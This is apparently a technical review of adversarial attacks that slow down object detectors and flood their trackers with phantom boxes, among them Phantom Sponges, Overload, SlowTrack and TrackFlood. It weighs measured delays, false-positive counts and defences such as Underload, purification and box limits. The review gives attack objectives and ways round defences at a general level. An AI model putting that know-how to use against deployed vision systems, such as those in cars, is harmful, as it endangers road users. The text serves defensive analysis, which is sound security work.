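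Gu and colleagues object that this calculation doesn't measure each attack on each platform, although the abstract states that the attacks can't generate the claimed increase in latency. Unlike such measurements, the calculation also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, because if processing the maximum number of boxes stays within the budget, no attack on NMS can exceed it.

*Overload* found that boxes surviving NMS can double its running time, so a benchmark with heavily overlapping boxes could underestimate the worst-case time by up to half.

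The maximum depends on the model. The retest puts it at about 25,000 candidates for YOLOv5 and 8,000 for YOLOv8. The difference matters most when NMS runs on an ordinary processor (CPU):

| Where NMS runs | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Within the budgets | Within the budgets |
| CPU | Can reach 2 seconds | Under 500 milliseconds |

A 2-second delay is a serious problem for an operator who runs YOLOv5 with NMS on a CPU, because a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 28 metres in that time. The difference in time between YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 is about what one would expect if the time grows with the square of the number of candidate boxes. YOLOv8 has a third as many, so it would need a ninth of the time, or about 0.22 seconds.

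But these limits hold only for images of 640 by 640 pixels. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of grid cells, so YOLOv8 would produce 33,600 candidates from an image of 1,280 by 1,280 pixels. That is more than YOLOv5 produces at the usual size, and enough to exceed the default admission cap of 30,000. An operator who enlarges the input to detect distant pedestrians would lose the protection the newer model gives.

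### How the time budget decides the verdict

Whether an attack causes a harmful delay also depends on how much time the system has to spare. Gu and colleagues give a formula for this. A system misses its deadline if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

where A is the factor by which the attack lengthens one stage, D is the deadline, T is the normal total time, and f is that stage's normal share of T. The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and that the attack slows only one of them.

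For example, Xia and colleagues reported that YOLOv5s on an RTX 3090 normally took 15.2 milliseconds in total, including 1.7 for NMS, so f is 0.11.

| Deadline | NMS time needed to miss it | Increase over normal NMS time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 ms | 16.5 ms | 9.7-fold |
| 100 ms | 86.5 ms | 51-fold |
| 500 ms | 486.5 ms | 286-fold |

The strongest version of Groundswell raised NMS time to 30.7 milliseconds, about 18 times the normal value. This just exceeds a 30-millisecond deadline but is far below a 100-millisecond one. Groundswell produced 19,000 candidates, and if NMS time grows with the square of that number, even all 25,200 would take only about 54 milliseconds. The retest's conclusion therefore looks right for a fast desktop GPU and the budgets it used.

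Smaller computers have less spare processing capacity. *Can't Slow me Down* reports that a latency attack cut the frame rate on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and vehicles, to 13 frames per second, and that the paper's defence restored it to 43. At 13 frames per second, each frame takes 77 milliseconds, which is too slow for a camera that records 30 frames per second but within a budget of 100 milliseconds. The paper treats the attack as a serious threat, but it would count as harmless in the retest, mostly because the deadlines differ.

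One earlier measurement is harder to reconcile with the retest. *Overload* recorded a median total time of 217.8 milliseconds for YOLOv5s on the Jetson NX, which exceeds the lowest budget even though NMS ran on a GPU. Differences in hardware or software could explain the discrepancy, but the result still suggests that the claim about GPUs shouldn't extend to every small device and every budget down to 100 milliseconds.

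Gu and colleagues conclude that a reported slowdown is specific to the combination of attack, model and configuration. They say that the original evaluations left out the settings that matter most: the input size, the confidence threshold, the limit before NMS and the NMS version. This is a little too harsh, since *Phantom Sponges* gives its confidence threshold and *Overload* gives its input size. But a reader still can't calculate from those papers how long the same attack would delay a different system.

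For Daedalus, which Wang and colleagues designed to make the output wrong and not late, the verdict on delay is mostly beside the point.

### What the box counts say about false positives

The retest also counted the boxes the detector reported. The table gives the YOLOv8n figures from the survey by Gu and colleagues. PDM-Pure is a purifier that uses a diffusion model (a kind of image generator) to remove adversarial changes from a picture before detection.

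| Setting | Boxes on clean images | Boxes under the four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Default, `max_det` = 300 | 6 | 152 to 300 |
| `max_det` = 10 | 5 | 6 to 8 |
| PDM-Pure | 5 | 5 |

The first row is the strongest evidence so far that these attacks inflate false positives on a detector newer than the ones Wang and colleagues used. If all 6 boxes on a clean image are correct and are still detected after the attack, 146 of the 152 boxes are false, a false-positive share of 96%. With 300 boxes the share is 98%. Both shares would be higher if the attack also hid some of the real objects. Since the attacks don't transfer between models, this attack must have been computed on YOLOv8n or a very similar model, which makes the test close to white-box.

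Besides being capped at 300, the counts are a limited measure of false positives because they don't separate phantom boxes from duplicates or show how many real objects the detector still found. If 152 is an average, the counts for individual images could also vary widely. For example, the average would be 152 if half the images had 300 boxes and half had 4.

Monteuuis and colleagues present the lower `max_det` as a successful defence. Gu and colleagues reply that it only caps the number of boxes that NMS outputs. The drop from 152–300 boxes to 6–8 therefore shows that the next stage receives fewer boxes per frame, but not that NMS ran faster or received fewer candidates.

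The size of the drop is also puzzling. Under at least one attack, the count reached the full 300, so a cap of 10 should have left 10 boxes on a typical image, but the highest count was 8. Something else may have differed between the two tests, such as the images or the confidence threshold.

Even a list of normal length can be wrong, because the cap selects boxes by score alone. If 5 of the 8 boxes are correct, the false-positive share is 38%, but if phantom boxes have displaced all the real ones, it is 100%. The result probably depends on the attack. Phantom Sponges does little to raise the scores of its phantom boxes beyond the confidence threshold, so the cap should remove them first. Overload's phantom boxes outranked most of the real ones in the original tests, so a short list could consist mainly of phantoms.

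A limit of 10 also suits COCO better than traffic images. BDD100K has about 18 labelled objects per image, so on a typical frame the detector would have to leave out at least 8 of them, even without an attack.

PDM-Pure gives better evidence of a real improvement because it changes the image before it reaches the detector. It probably reduces the number of candidates entering NMS as well as the number of reported boxes. The count also fell to 4 or 5 on YOLOv8x and YOLOv12n, the two other models the survey reports results for. A matching count still doesn't prove that the detector reported the same objects as before. Checking that would require comparing the boxes with the ground truth.

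The third defence was JPEG compression, which many camera systems already apply. It discards fine detail, including some of the adversarial pattern. On YOLOv8n, it brought the count back to the clean level for three attacks but left 55 boxes under Overload. On YOLOv12n, it left 64 under Daedalus. If 5 boxes were correct in each case, 91% and 92% of the boxes would be false positives, so compression can remove most of the extra boxes and still leave a list that is nearly all false.

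Gu and colleagues add that the attackers in these tests didn't adapt to the purifier or the compression. An attacker who expects JPEG compression can include an approximation of it when computing the gradient, and so look for a pattern that survives it.

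## Trackers, and detectors without non-maximum suppression

The retest by Monteuuis and colleagues examined only the boxes the detector reports. In a car or a robot, those boxes usually go to a tracker, a program that links boxes from successive frames to work out where each object is heading. A tracker can discard false positives that flicker on and off. But it keeps a record of objects for a while after they disappear, so false boxes can build up from frame to frame.

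### How a tracker turns boxes into tracks

Driving systems mostly use tracking by detection, which Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. The tracker keeps a track for each object, a record of its position and velocity, and repeats four steps for every frame:

1. **Predict:** a Kalman filter, which combines a model of motion with noisy measurements, estimates where each tracked object should be now.
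2. **Match:** the tracker compares every predicted box with every detected box, usually by IoU, and looks for the best overall pairing.
3. **Update:** a matched track takes its new position and velocity from its box. An unmatched box starts a provisional track, which the tracker confirms once the detector has found the object in several consecutive frames.
4. **Delete:** a confirmed track without a match stays in memory as "lost", and the tracker deletes it after a set number of frames.

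If a passing van hides our parked car for half a second, the tracker keeps the car's track and resumes it when the car reappears. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation to confirm a track after 0.2 seconds (6 frames at 30 frames per second) and delete it after 2 seconds (60 frames) without a match. They note that real systems usually use smaller values.

The second step takes the most computation. With 8 tracks and 8 boxes, the tracker compares 64 pairs. Finding the best pairing can then take time proportional to the cube of the number of tracks or boxes, whichever is larger.

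Suppose an attacker makes the detector report 300 boxes per frame, the default limit in the Ultralytics code, and none match an existing track. If the tracker keeps each one for 30 frames, it can accumulate nearly 9,000 tracks, and each new frame then requires about 2.7 million comparisons. The `max_det` setting limits how many boxes enter the tracker per frame, but not how many tracks accumulate.

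That total is an upper bound. A tracker that drops provisional tracks as soon as they miss a frame would never accumulate boxes that move to a new place every frame. To get near 9,000, the attacker has to hold each group of boxes still until the tracker confirms it before starting another group elsewhere.

### How much noise a tracker absorbs

Jia and colleagues argue that tracking protects a system from most attacks on its detector. To erase a stop sign from the tracker's output, an attacker has to hide it for 60 frames in a row, because a single detection is enough to maintain the track. They put the required success rate at over 98% (59 of 60 frames) and say that no existing attack came close. If the frames were independent, even an attack that succeeded 98% of the time would have only a 30% chance of hiding the sign in all 60.

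But this figure is for hiding an object, and adding one requires much less. With the recommended settings, a phantom box only has to appear in about the same place for six consecutive frames. If it has a 50% chance of appearing in each frame, the chance of six in a row is 1.6%, while at 90% it is 53%. Jia and colleagues consider it very difficult to create a false track directly, which may be true with a patch that works only some of the time. It is probably easier with a universal perturbation, which stays fixed in the image and can raise the same candidates in frame after frame.

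A single well-placed false box can also seriously mislead a tracker. Jia and colleagues propose a patch that hides the real box on a car and creates a false one slightly to the side, close enough for the tracker to match it to the car's track. The track picks up a false sideways velocity and drifts away from the car, so a parked car could seem to pull out into the road.

The tests ran in software on 20 BDD driving clips, using YOLOv3. Attacking three consecutive frames almost always worked, whereas an attack that only hid the car succeeded at most 25% of the time. The first attack would barely raise a count of false positives, because it adds one false box per frame.

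### SlowTrack

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) delays the whole system by exploiting the tracker's memory. The attack divides the image into regions and creates a group of phantom boxes in one region at a time. It holds each group in place until the tracker confirms the tracks, then moves to the next region. Before the tracker can delete a group's tracks, the attack makes the boxes reappear for one frame, which resets the count toward deletion.

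If the tracker confirms tracks after 2 frames and deletes them after 30, this schedule can keep 29 groups alive, which would be 8,700 tracks at 300 boxes per group. Ma and colleagues say the attacker needs the detector's weights but not the tracker's exact settings. But their scheduling algorithm takes the confirmation and deletion times as inputs, so the attacker would at least have to guess them, perhaps from published defaults.

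The loss has three terms, which raise confidence scores, shrink boxes, and make reappearing boxes match the tracks they are meant to preserve. With SORT, a simple tracker, behind YOLOv5, the number of tracks rose by 73.5 times its normal value. It still rose by 63.9 times without the shrinking term, but without the score term the number of tracks hardly changed. Daedalus lacked this kind of test, and the result supports the suspicion that such attacks get most of their false boxes by raising scores.

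The researchers tested four combinations of detector and tracker on BDD and on MOT17, a set of pedestrian videos. The table gives the time per frame in milliseconds on MOT17 with an RTX 2080 Ti. The normal times are approximations calculated from the reported increases.

| Tracker | Normal | Phantom Sponges | Overload | SlowTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT with YOLOv5 | 21 | 199 | 411 | 1,082 |
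| FairMOT | 44 | 359 | 914 | 1,731 |
| ByteTrack | 60 | 188 | 427 | 621 |
| BoT-SORT | 160 | 2,460 | 3,195 | 4,101 |

All four SlowTrack times exceed 500 milliseconds, the longest time limit in the retest by Monteuuis and colleagues. That retest measured only NMS time, so its reassuring result for GPUs doesn't extend to the tracker. But even without an attack, BoT-SORT took 160 milliseconds per frame, which was already too slow to keep up with an ordinary camera.

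Across all trackers, datasets and GPUs, the running time of the tracking stage increased by an average of 453.8 times its normal value, and that of the whole pipeline by 28.4 times. The pipeline's increase was much smaller because tracking normally takes only a small part of the total time. Excluding FairMOT on BDD would lower the average increase for the tracking stage to 210 times.

A later measurement found a much smaller slowdown. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports that on a Jetson AGX Orin, SlowTrack raised ByteTrack's average number of stored tracks from 20.5 to 1,677.7 and its tracking time from 3.3 to 139.9 milliseconds. That is 43 times the normal time, whereas Ma and colleagues had measured increases of 169 to 341 times. At 30 frames per second, 140 milliseconds is still longer than four frames.

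In the same measurement, tracking accuracy (MOTA) fell from 57.2 to 1.1. MOTA subtracts missed objects, false objects and mistaken identities from 100%, each as a share of the number of real objects, so a score near 1 means that these errors together roughly equalled the number of real objects. The scored output therefore contained at most about one false object per real one, even though the tracker was storing about 80 times as many tracks as usual. A tracker stores lost tracks but reports only active ones, so a flood of false detections can slow it a lot without adding thousands of false objects to its output.

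### Crashes in a simulator

Ma and colleagues also simulated the effect of such delays on a car running Baidu's Apollo driving system. In one scenario another vehicle changed lanes, and the other scenario took place at a junction with a stop sign. They ran each of the four trackers ten times per scenario.

| Attack | Runs ending in a crash |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Phantom Sponges | 20% |
| Overload | 41% |
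| SlowTrack | 95% |

SlowTrack's introduction gives a crash rate of 70%, but its detailed results support the 95% in its abstract. The researchers modelled the delay from their earlier measurements and injected it into the driving system, rather than showing altered images to the simulated car. The crashes are good evidence that Apollo, in that configuration, can't handle a delay of about a second, but they don't show that an attacker could cause such a delay on a road.

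Ma and colleagues say it is unclear whether SlowTrack works in the physical world. A version with a visible patch caused a longer delay than the faint noise did, but they tested it only in software. By contrast, *SlowPerception* (2024) used projected light to fill trackers with an average of 1,918 tracks.

### How detectors do without NMS

Some newer detectors output one box per object without non-maximum suppression. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 still make 8,400 predictions for a 640 by 640 pixel image, but their training assigns each object to a single prediction. If two neighbouring predictions fit our parked car, the network learns to give one a high score and the other a low one.

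RT-DETR is a transformer-based detector with 300 queries, each of which produces one box with class scores, whatever the image contains. During training, an algorithm matches every real object to one query, and the other queries learn to predict "no object". In their survey, Gu and colleagues point out that detectors of this type normally do this matching only in training, so an attacker can't slow the matching down when the detector is in use.

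Removing NMS eliminates the delay it caused and makes the overlap between boxes irrelevant, so an attacker gains nothing by shrinking boxes as Daedalus does. But the detector still reports a phantom box on empty road if the attacker can raise the score of a prediction there above the threshold.

Duplicates may even become easier to create without NMS. NMS deletes the second of two heavily overlapping boxes on our car, however high its score is. A detector without NMS would report both as soon as the attacker raised the second score above the threshold. The network has learned to keep that score low, but an attack on the scores works directly against this learned behavior. Removing NMS also removes its limit on how many large boxes fit in an image, although RT-DETR can't report more than 300 boxes in total.

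### TrackFlood

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, attacked the trackers behind YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR. They assume an attacker who has the detector's weights and can alter the camera image digitally. For the two YOLO models, the attack maximises two quantities:

- **flood:** the sum of w over all predictions, where w = σ(50 × (confidence − 0.25))
- **spread:** the variance of the boxes' horizontal positions plus that of their vertical positions, with each box weighted by w

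The flood term is a smooth count of the boxes above the confidence threshold of 0.25. A box with a confidence of 0.05 counts as almost 0, one at 0.24 as 0.38, one at 0.26 as 0.62 and one at 0.90 as 1. As with Phantom Sponges, the loss gives little reward for raising a box's confidence far past the threshold. This method worked less well on RT-DETR, so for that detector the loss pushes all 300 confidence scores towards 0.55.

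The spread term should stop phantom boxes from clustering where the tracker could treat them as one object, but it may have very little effect. Positions run from 0 to 1, so each variance is at most 0.25, and the researchers multiply the term by 0.1. Spreading the boxes therefore adds at most 0.05 to the objective, while one more box adds about 1. The researchers didn't test the attack without this term.

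The test images came from KITTI's driving videos. The researchers computed a universal perturbation for each detector and timed detection and tracking on a Jetson AGX Orin, with the detector on the GPU and the tracker on the CPU. The detector's time stayed between 0.99 and 1.01 times its normal value at every budget. The table shows the combined time for detection and tracking as a multiple of normal, and the share of frames that took longer than 33 milliseconds.

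| Detector | Tracker | Budget 8/255 | Budget 32/255 | Late frames at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-n | ByteTrack | 1.47 | 6.90 | 62% |
| YOLOv10-n | OC-SORT | 2.11 | 13.54 | 100% |
| YOLO26-n | ByteTrack | 1.18 | 3.10 | 0% |
| YOLO26-n | OC-SORT | 1.37 | 5.09 | 72% |
| RT-DETR-l | ByteTrack | 1.09 | 1.90 | 26% |
| RT-DETR-l | OC-SORT | 1.11 | 2.19 | 78% |

At 8/255, no frame in these six combinations missed the deadline. The severe delays required changing pixel values by up to 32/255, which people would probably notice. BoT-SORT did miss deadlines at 8/255, but mostly because it first corrects for camera movement. This correction takes so long that BoT-SORT was already late on 6% to 70% of frames at 4/255, when the attack had almost no effect.

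These multiples apply only if the tracker starts after the detector has finished. If the two run in parallel on successive frames, a slower tracker doesn't reduce the frame rate until it takes longer per frame than the detector. Beyond that point, the frame rate is inversely proportional to the tracker's time per frame.

### How many false boxes reach the tracker

The paper also reports average box counts, which are more informative about false positives than the delays are. These averages are for a budget of 8/255 with ByteTrack and come from a separate set of measurements, so they don't correspond exactly to the delays above.

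| Detector | Boxes per frame, clean | Boxes per frame, attacked | Active tracks, clean | Active tracks, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26-n | 6.0 | 9.1 | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| YOLOv10-n | 5.9 | 14.2 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| RT-DETR-l | 22.8 | 65.4 | 7.8 | 28.8 |

If every clean box is correct and survives the attack, false positives make up 34% of YOLO26's boxes, 58% of YOLOv10's and 65% of RT-DETR's. The researchers didn't compare the boxes with the ground truth, and some of RT-DETR's 22.8 clean boxes are probably false already. At 32/255, YOLOv10 reported 238 boxes per frame, which would make its false-positive share about 98%.

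An NMS-free detector is therefore still vulnerable to false-positive inflation, but the increase is modest at the smaller budget. Daedalus left thousands of boxes per image on YOLOv3, but it altered each image separately, while TrackFlood's universal pattern has to work on every frame. In one example frame from the TrackFlood paper, YOLO26's count rose from 7 to 40.

RT-DETR's 43 extra boxes produced 21 extra tracks, so the tracker filtered out about half of them. For the two YOLO models, most of the extra boxes seem to have become tracks. This fits the idea that a fixed pattern creates phantoms in the same places long enough for the tracker to confirm them.

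There are two reasons to treat the counts with caution. First, the researchers pooled frames from the KITTI videos and used 80% for training and 20% for testing, so some test frames may be nearly identical to frames the attack trained on. A separate test avoids this problem by using four complete videos kept out of training, and the attack still slowed every detector's tracker on average. Second, many of the phantoms were labeled as objects such as chairs and umbrellas, which a driving system could discard by class before tracking. The attack might do better if it targeted only cars and people, but the researchers didn't try this.

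### A limit on the boxes admitted to the tracker

Gu and colleagues also tested a simple defence against TrackFlood. It passes the tracker either only the K highest-scoring boxes or at most three boxes from each cell of a grid over the image. The table shows the results with ByteTrack at 8/255.

| Detector | Limit | Clean boxes admitted | Time under attack, as a multiple of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
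| RT-DETR-l | None | 100% | 1.08 |
| RT-DETR-l | 20 boxes | 70% | 1.06 |
| RT-DETR-l | 10 boxes | 42% | 1.01 |
| RT-DETR-l | 3 per cell | 33% | 1.04 |
| YOLO26-n | None | 100% | 1.17 |
| YOLO26-n | 10 boxes | 95% | 1.10 |
| YOLO26-n | 5 boxes | 67% | 1.03 |
| YOLO26-n | 3 per cell | 88% | 1.09 |

On these figures, the defence does more harm than the attack. With RT-DETR, the limit of 10 boxes avoids a 7% delay that caused no missed deadlines, but it discards 58% of the boxes on clean images. The share of real objects lost may be smaller than 58%, because the limit removes the lowest-scoring boxes first and some of those are probably false. The researchers counted only boxes, so they can't say how many cars or pedestrians the tracker lost.

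The limit would be more useful against a heavy flood like the one at 32/255, but the tests don't include that case. It would also reduce accumulation, since with 10 boxes per frame and a memory of 30 frames, the tracker can store about 300 tracks instead of 9,000. But like `max_det`, the limit selects boxes by score, so an attacker who knows about it could try to fill it with high-scoring phantoms.

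### AFOG and transformer-based detectors

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues presented AFOG in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025) and tested it on 12 transformer-based detectors using COCO. This is the attack that lost most of its effect on DETR when Winter and colleagues resized the images. AFOG multiplies the perturbation at each pixel by a weight and learns these weights along with the perturbation, so that the changes concentrate where they have the most effect. It takes ten steps and has the same budget as TOG, about 8/255.

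A variant called AFOG-F aims to create false objects. It takes the detector's predictions on the clean image, including those with low confidence, and sets all their scores to 1. It then alters the image to bring the detector's output closer to these rescored predictions. The table gives mAP for five of the detectors.

| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 42.1 | 4.1 | 9.8 |
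| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.4 |
| Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 4.3 |

AFOG-F lowered mAP to between 1.4 and 11.3 across all 12 detectors. These results show that transformers have little resistance to an attacker who has their weights, although attacks computed on other detectors often transfer poorly to them.

The main results measure the attack's effect only by mAP and don't report how many false positives it creates or their share of the output. As with TOG, these scores can't separate the effect of false positives from damage to the real detections.

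Yahn and colleagues also show an image on which they consider the standard AFOG attack a failure because DETR still detected the main subject. The attack had concentrated on a distant person and created many false objects around them.

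## Defences and what they cost

A defence can act on the image, the detector's training, the candidate boxes before NMS, NMS itself, or the boxes NMS outputs. Stopping phantom boxes from forming reduces both false positives and delay, whereas a filter after NMS cannot reduce the time NMS takes.

A defence also needs testing against an attacker who knows about it, because an attack that fails at first may succeed after an easy fix. Gu and colleagues conclude in their survey that nobody has tested any of the defences it covers against a latency attacker who adapts to them. They describe one such test on a related kind of system, in which the defences failed.

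### Cleaning the image

In the retest by Monteuuis and colleagues, JPEG compression and a diffusion purifier removed most or all of the extra boxes. Wang and colleagues tried an autoencoder against Daedalus, but more than 60% of the boxes were still false. Cleaning the image probably also reduces the delay an attack causes, because it happens before the network produces candidate boxes. But a purifier has to process every frame, attacked or not, and the published results report box counts without the time this takes.

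Resizing the image is simpler. Gu and colleagues report that it cut NMS time by 90% on an attacked YOLOv5-large model. Resizing can disturb the attacker's pattern, although an attacker who expects it could allow for it. Shrinking the image also reduces the number of candidates, whatever the attacker knows. At 320 by 320 pixels, YOLOv5 has 6,300 candidates instead of 25,200, which reduces the maximum number of pairs NMS has to compare to about a sixteenth. However, shrinking the image also makes distant pedestrians smaller, which can make them harder to detect.

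Only one test used an attacker who knew about the defence. It involved a small model that sends an input to a larger model in the cloud when its own confidence is low. The attack lowers that confidence to overload the cloud. Researchers tried twelve ways of preprocessing the input, including JPEG compression, median filtering and random resizing. By using approximate gradients and averaging over random versions of the preprocessing, attackers brought the share of inputs sent to the cloud back up to at least 99.8% against all twelve. Both techniques should also work against detectors, so the good results for JPEG compression may not hold against an attacker who accounts for it.

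### Underload: training against phantoms in the background

Adversarial training exposes a detector to attacks during training so that it learns to give the correct output anyway. Winter and colleagues used a mixture of attacks, which helped less against Phantom Sponges than against the other attacks. Underload, the defence in *Can't Slow me Down*, is designed specifically for latency attacks and takes the hardware into account.

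It models the time NMS needs for C candidates as

NMS time = αC²/S + βC/B

Here S is the GPU's speed at computing IoUs, B is the bandwidth between the GPU and the CPU, and α and β are scaling constants. The first term covers comparing boxes and the second covers moving data between the processors. In the researchers' measurements, comparisons dominated on small Jetson computers and data transfer on larger GPUs, so a faster GPU doesn't completely remove the bottleneck.

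The hardware's capacity is the largest C that NMS can process before the deadline. Suppose 10,000 candidates take 8 milliseconds to compare and 2 to transfer, and the network itself takes 13.3 milliseconds. At 30 frames per second, NMS has 20 milliseconds left, enough for about 14,600 candidates. At 60 frames per second it has 3.3 milliseconds, enough for about 5,300. (The paper also prints a formula that is meant to solve the equation for C, but it contains a sign error. With these numbers it would require the square root of a negative number.)

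Underload concentrates on the background because, in the researchers' tests, creating a phantom there took smaller pixel changes than creating one on a real object. The difference was especially clear on BDD, where small vehicles and pedestrians leave much of the image empty.

At each training step, Underload computes a faint perturbation that worsens the detector's objectness scores. This simple attack can stand in for a real latency attack because the two had similar effects on the network's output. Their cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was mostly between 0.875 and 0.95, compared with less than 0.2 for an attack on the class scores.

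Underload then removes the perturbation from a rectangle over each real object and trains the detector on the result. Larger rectangles preserved more accuracy on clean images, but accuracy under attack was highest when the rectangles covered about 90% of the object's size. The hardware's capacity determines when this process stops, so a slower device may need a different model.

### What Underload costs in accuracy

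The table gives mAP at a matching IoU of 0.5, with and without Underload. The attacks have an L2 budget of 70.

| Detector and dataset | Clean, without | Clean, with | Overload, without | Overload, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, PASCAL VOC | 73.3 | 68.9 | 4.5 | 53.3 |
| YOLOv5s, COCO | 51.3 | 43.6 | 7.9 | 36.7 |
| YOLOv5s, BDD | 50.7 | 34.6 | 4.7 | 26.5 |
| YOLOv8s, PASCAL VOC | 82.5 | 72.6 | 7.7 | 66.5 |
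| YOLOv8s, COCO | 57.7 | 45.7 | 20.1 | 42.0 |
| YOLOv8s, BDD | 53.4 | 39.3 | 5.7 | 36.0 |

The paper highlights Underload's best result, a loss of 4.4 points on clean PASCAL VOC images, where two older methods of adversarial training lost 15.6 and 17.4. On BDD, Underload's defence lowers YOLOv5s's clean score by 16.1 points, almost a third, and the older methods score nearly as high, at 34.0 and 33.8. A car using the defence would have this lower accuracy on every journey, whether or not anyone attacked it.

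Against weak attacks, the defended detector can be less accurate than the ordinary one. At an L2 budget of 20 on PASCAL VOC, the ordinary YOLOv5s scored 70.9 mAP against Daedalus and 70.2 against Phantom Sponges, while the defended version scored 68.4 and 68.3. At budgets of 30 and above, the defended version did better against all three attacks. However, the ordinary detector could have produced many low-confidence false positives without losing much mAP.

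### What it saves in time

Underload restored normal speed on every device. On the Jetson Orin NX, the three detectors tested returned to 13, 17 and 23 milliseconds per image, or about 77, 59 and 43 frames per second. The researchers also converted the models to the export formats ONNX and TensorRT. The table gives the time per image for YOLOv5s in milliseconds.

| Device | Format | Clean, without Underload | Overload, without | Overload, with |
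|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Xavier NX | ONNX | 57.7 | 447.2 | 56.0 |
| Jetson Xavier NX | TensorRT | 30.8 | 418.5 | 31.0 |
| Jetson Orin NX | ONNX | 30.3 | 100.8 | 29.8 |
| Jetson Orin NX | TensorRT | 19.2 | 87.7 | 19.9 |
| 1650 Ti laptop | ONNX | 19.4 | 69.2 | 18.7 |
| 1650 Ti laptop | TensorRT | 14.1 | 64.9 | 14.0 |
| RTX 4070 Ti Super | ONNX | 7.4 | 31.1 | 7.0 |
| RTX 4070 Ti Super | TensorRT | 6.3 | 28.6 | 6.3 |

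With TensorRT on the Xavier NX, the attack cut the detector's speed from 32 frames per second to about 2, and Underload restored it to 32. TensorRT sped up the network but did little for the attacked detector, because the researchers converted only the network and not NMS. The times of over 400 milliseconds are another reason to doubt that the retest's reassuring conclusion about GPUs applies to small devices.

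On YOLOv8s, which has a third as many candidates, Overload added only 1 to 4 milliseconds on any device. An operator who worries only about delay would therefore gain little on this model from a defence that lowers clean mAP by 10 to 14 points. The reason to use the defence on YOLOv8s would be better accuracy under attack.

Underload probably reduces false positives as well as delay, but the paper gives no count of them. The recovery in mAP suggests that few high-scoring false positives remain. The recovery in speed is weaker evidence, because NMS time hardly rises until the number of candidates passes a certain point, so a fast detector could still output hundreds of false positives.

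Underload shows Overload perturbations for models trained with different rectangles, so at least some of the attacks probably used the retrained weights. But it reports no attack designed to defeat the defence. An obvious attack of this kind would place phantoms on and around real objects, where Underload trains the detector least.

### Training on synthesised false positives

Developers can also train a detector on false objects made for the purpose. Zhou, Luo and colleagues tried this in *Targeted False Positive Synthesis via Detector-guided Adversarial Diffusion Attacker* (2025), using detectors that look for polyps (growths in the bowel) in colonoscopy images. Too many false alarms distract doctors during an examination.

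Researchers trained a diffusion model on colonoscopy images but ignored its errors inside the boxes around polyps, so it learned only the background. The model then repainted a chosen area of a real image. At each step, the researchers adjusted the image to make the detector more likely to report a polyp there. The results included folds and bright reflections. The researchers added these images to the detector's training set without labelling the new features as polyps.

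| Detector and dataset | False-positive share before | After | Recall before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO, Kvasir | 5.9% | 1.7% | 94.0% | 95.6% |
| YOLO, hospital images | 10.6% | 5.8% | 81.3% | 84.5% |
| DETR, Kvasir | 5.0% | 2.0% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| DETR, hospital images | 12.7% | 8.2% | 57.4% | 59.2% |

The false-positive share fell in all four tests and recall rose slightly, so the method didn't work by suppressing detections across the board. These percentages come from small counts. Of Kvasir's 1,000 images, 100 were for testing. If each shows one polyp, YOLO's false boxes fell from about six to two.

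The background-only model was essential. When Zhou and colleagues used a generator that had also been trained on polyps, the detectors performed worse than they did without the extra images, because some of the "false" objects looked like real polyps. The same mistake in a driving dataset could train a detector to ignore pedestrians.

Zhou and colleagues didn't test their method against any attacker or measure the delay it adds. It teaches a detector to reject things that naturally resemble the target, and phantoms made from faint noise may be a different problem. Training YOLO on images altered by two ordinary adversarial attacks improved its precision on Kvasir by only about one percentage point, so training on one kind of false object seems to help little with the other.

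### Limiting the boxes that enter NMS

Capping the number of candidate boxes limits how much work NMS does. If an image contains 20 real objects with one candidate box each, and an attacker adds 5,000 phantom boxes that don't overlap anything, NMS would compare about 12.6 million pairs. If the system admits only the 100 highest-scoring boxes, NMS would compare 4,950 pairs, however many phantoms the attacker adds.

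| Setting | Real objects reported | Phantoms reported | False-positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20 | 5,000 | 99.6% |
| Limit of 100, phantoms score lower | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| Limit of 100, phantoms score higher | 0 | 100 | 100% |

In the last row, the detector answers on time but has lost every real object, so a limit protects only its timing. An informed attacker needs only 100 phantoms that outscore the real objects, which is much easier than creating 5,000. In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in the limit they placed in front of the tracker, which they tested only against an attack that did not account for it.

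Dividing the box limit among regions of the image helps if the phantoms are concentrated in one place. With four boxes allowed in each of 25 regions, phantoms in the sky can't displace a pedestrian on the pavement. But the attacker can put four high-scoring phantoms in every region, and even without an attack, the detector can report only four people from a crowd inside one region.

*Can't Slow me Down* argues that a fixed limit is hard to choose, because a high one admits phantoms and a low one discards real objects in crowded scenes. This is a good objection to using a limit against false positives, but an operator who only wants to meet a deadline can set the limit to the hardware's capacity. For the device in the earlier example, that is about 14,600 boxes at 30 frames per second. An ordinary image produces only a hundred or so candidates, so the limit would not affect normal use.

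Raising the confidence threshold also reduces the number of candidates. According to Gu and colleagues, *SlowTrack* found that a higher threshold didn't stop its attack and lowered recall on clean images. Raising the threshold might work better against Phantom Sponges, unless the attacker knew the new threshold and designed the attack to exceed it.

### Giving NMS a fixed running time

Constant-time NMS would take equally long for every image, so the response time would no longer reveal how many candidate boxes there were. Biton and colleagues discuss it as a remedy for the timing leak they exploited, but they didn't build it. Gu and colleagues' survey lists it in a table of defences as removing the variation in NMS time, but this is its expected effect in theory, not a measured result.

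The fixed time has to cover the worst case, so every frame would take as long as the slowest possible attacked one, and the output would still contain the same false positives. Biton and colleagues call the idea impractical for real-time systems because ordinary greedy NMS can take minutes or even hours in the worst case. They say that adding random delays instead doesn't always hide the leak, and that the delays would have to be about as large as the timing variation they are meant to hide.

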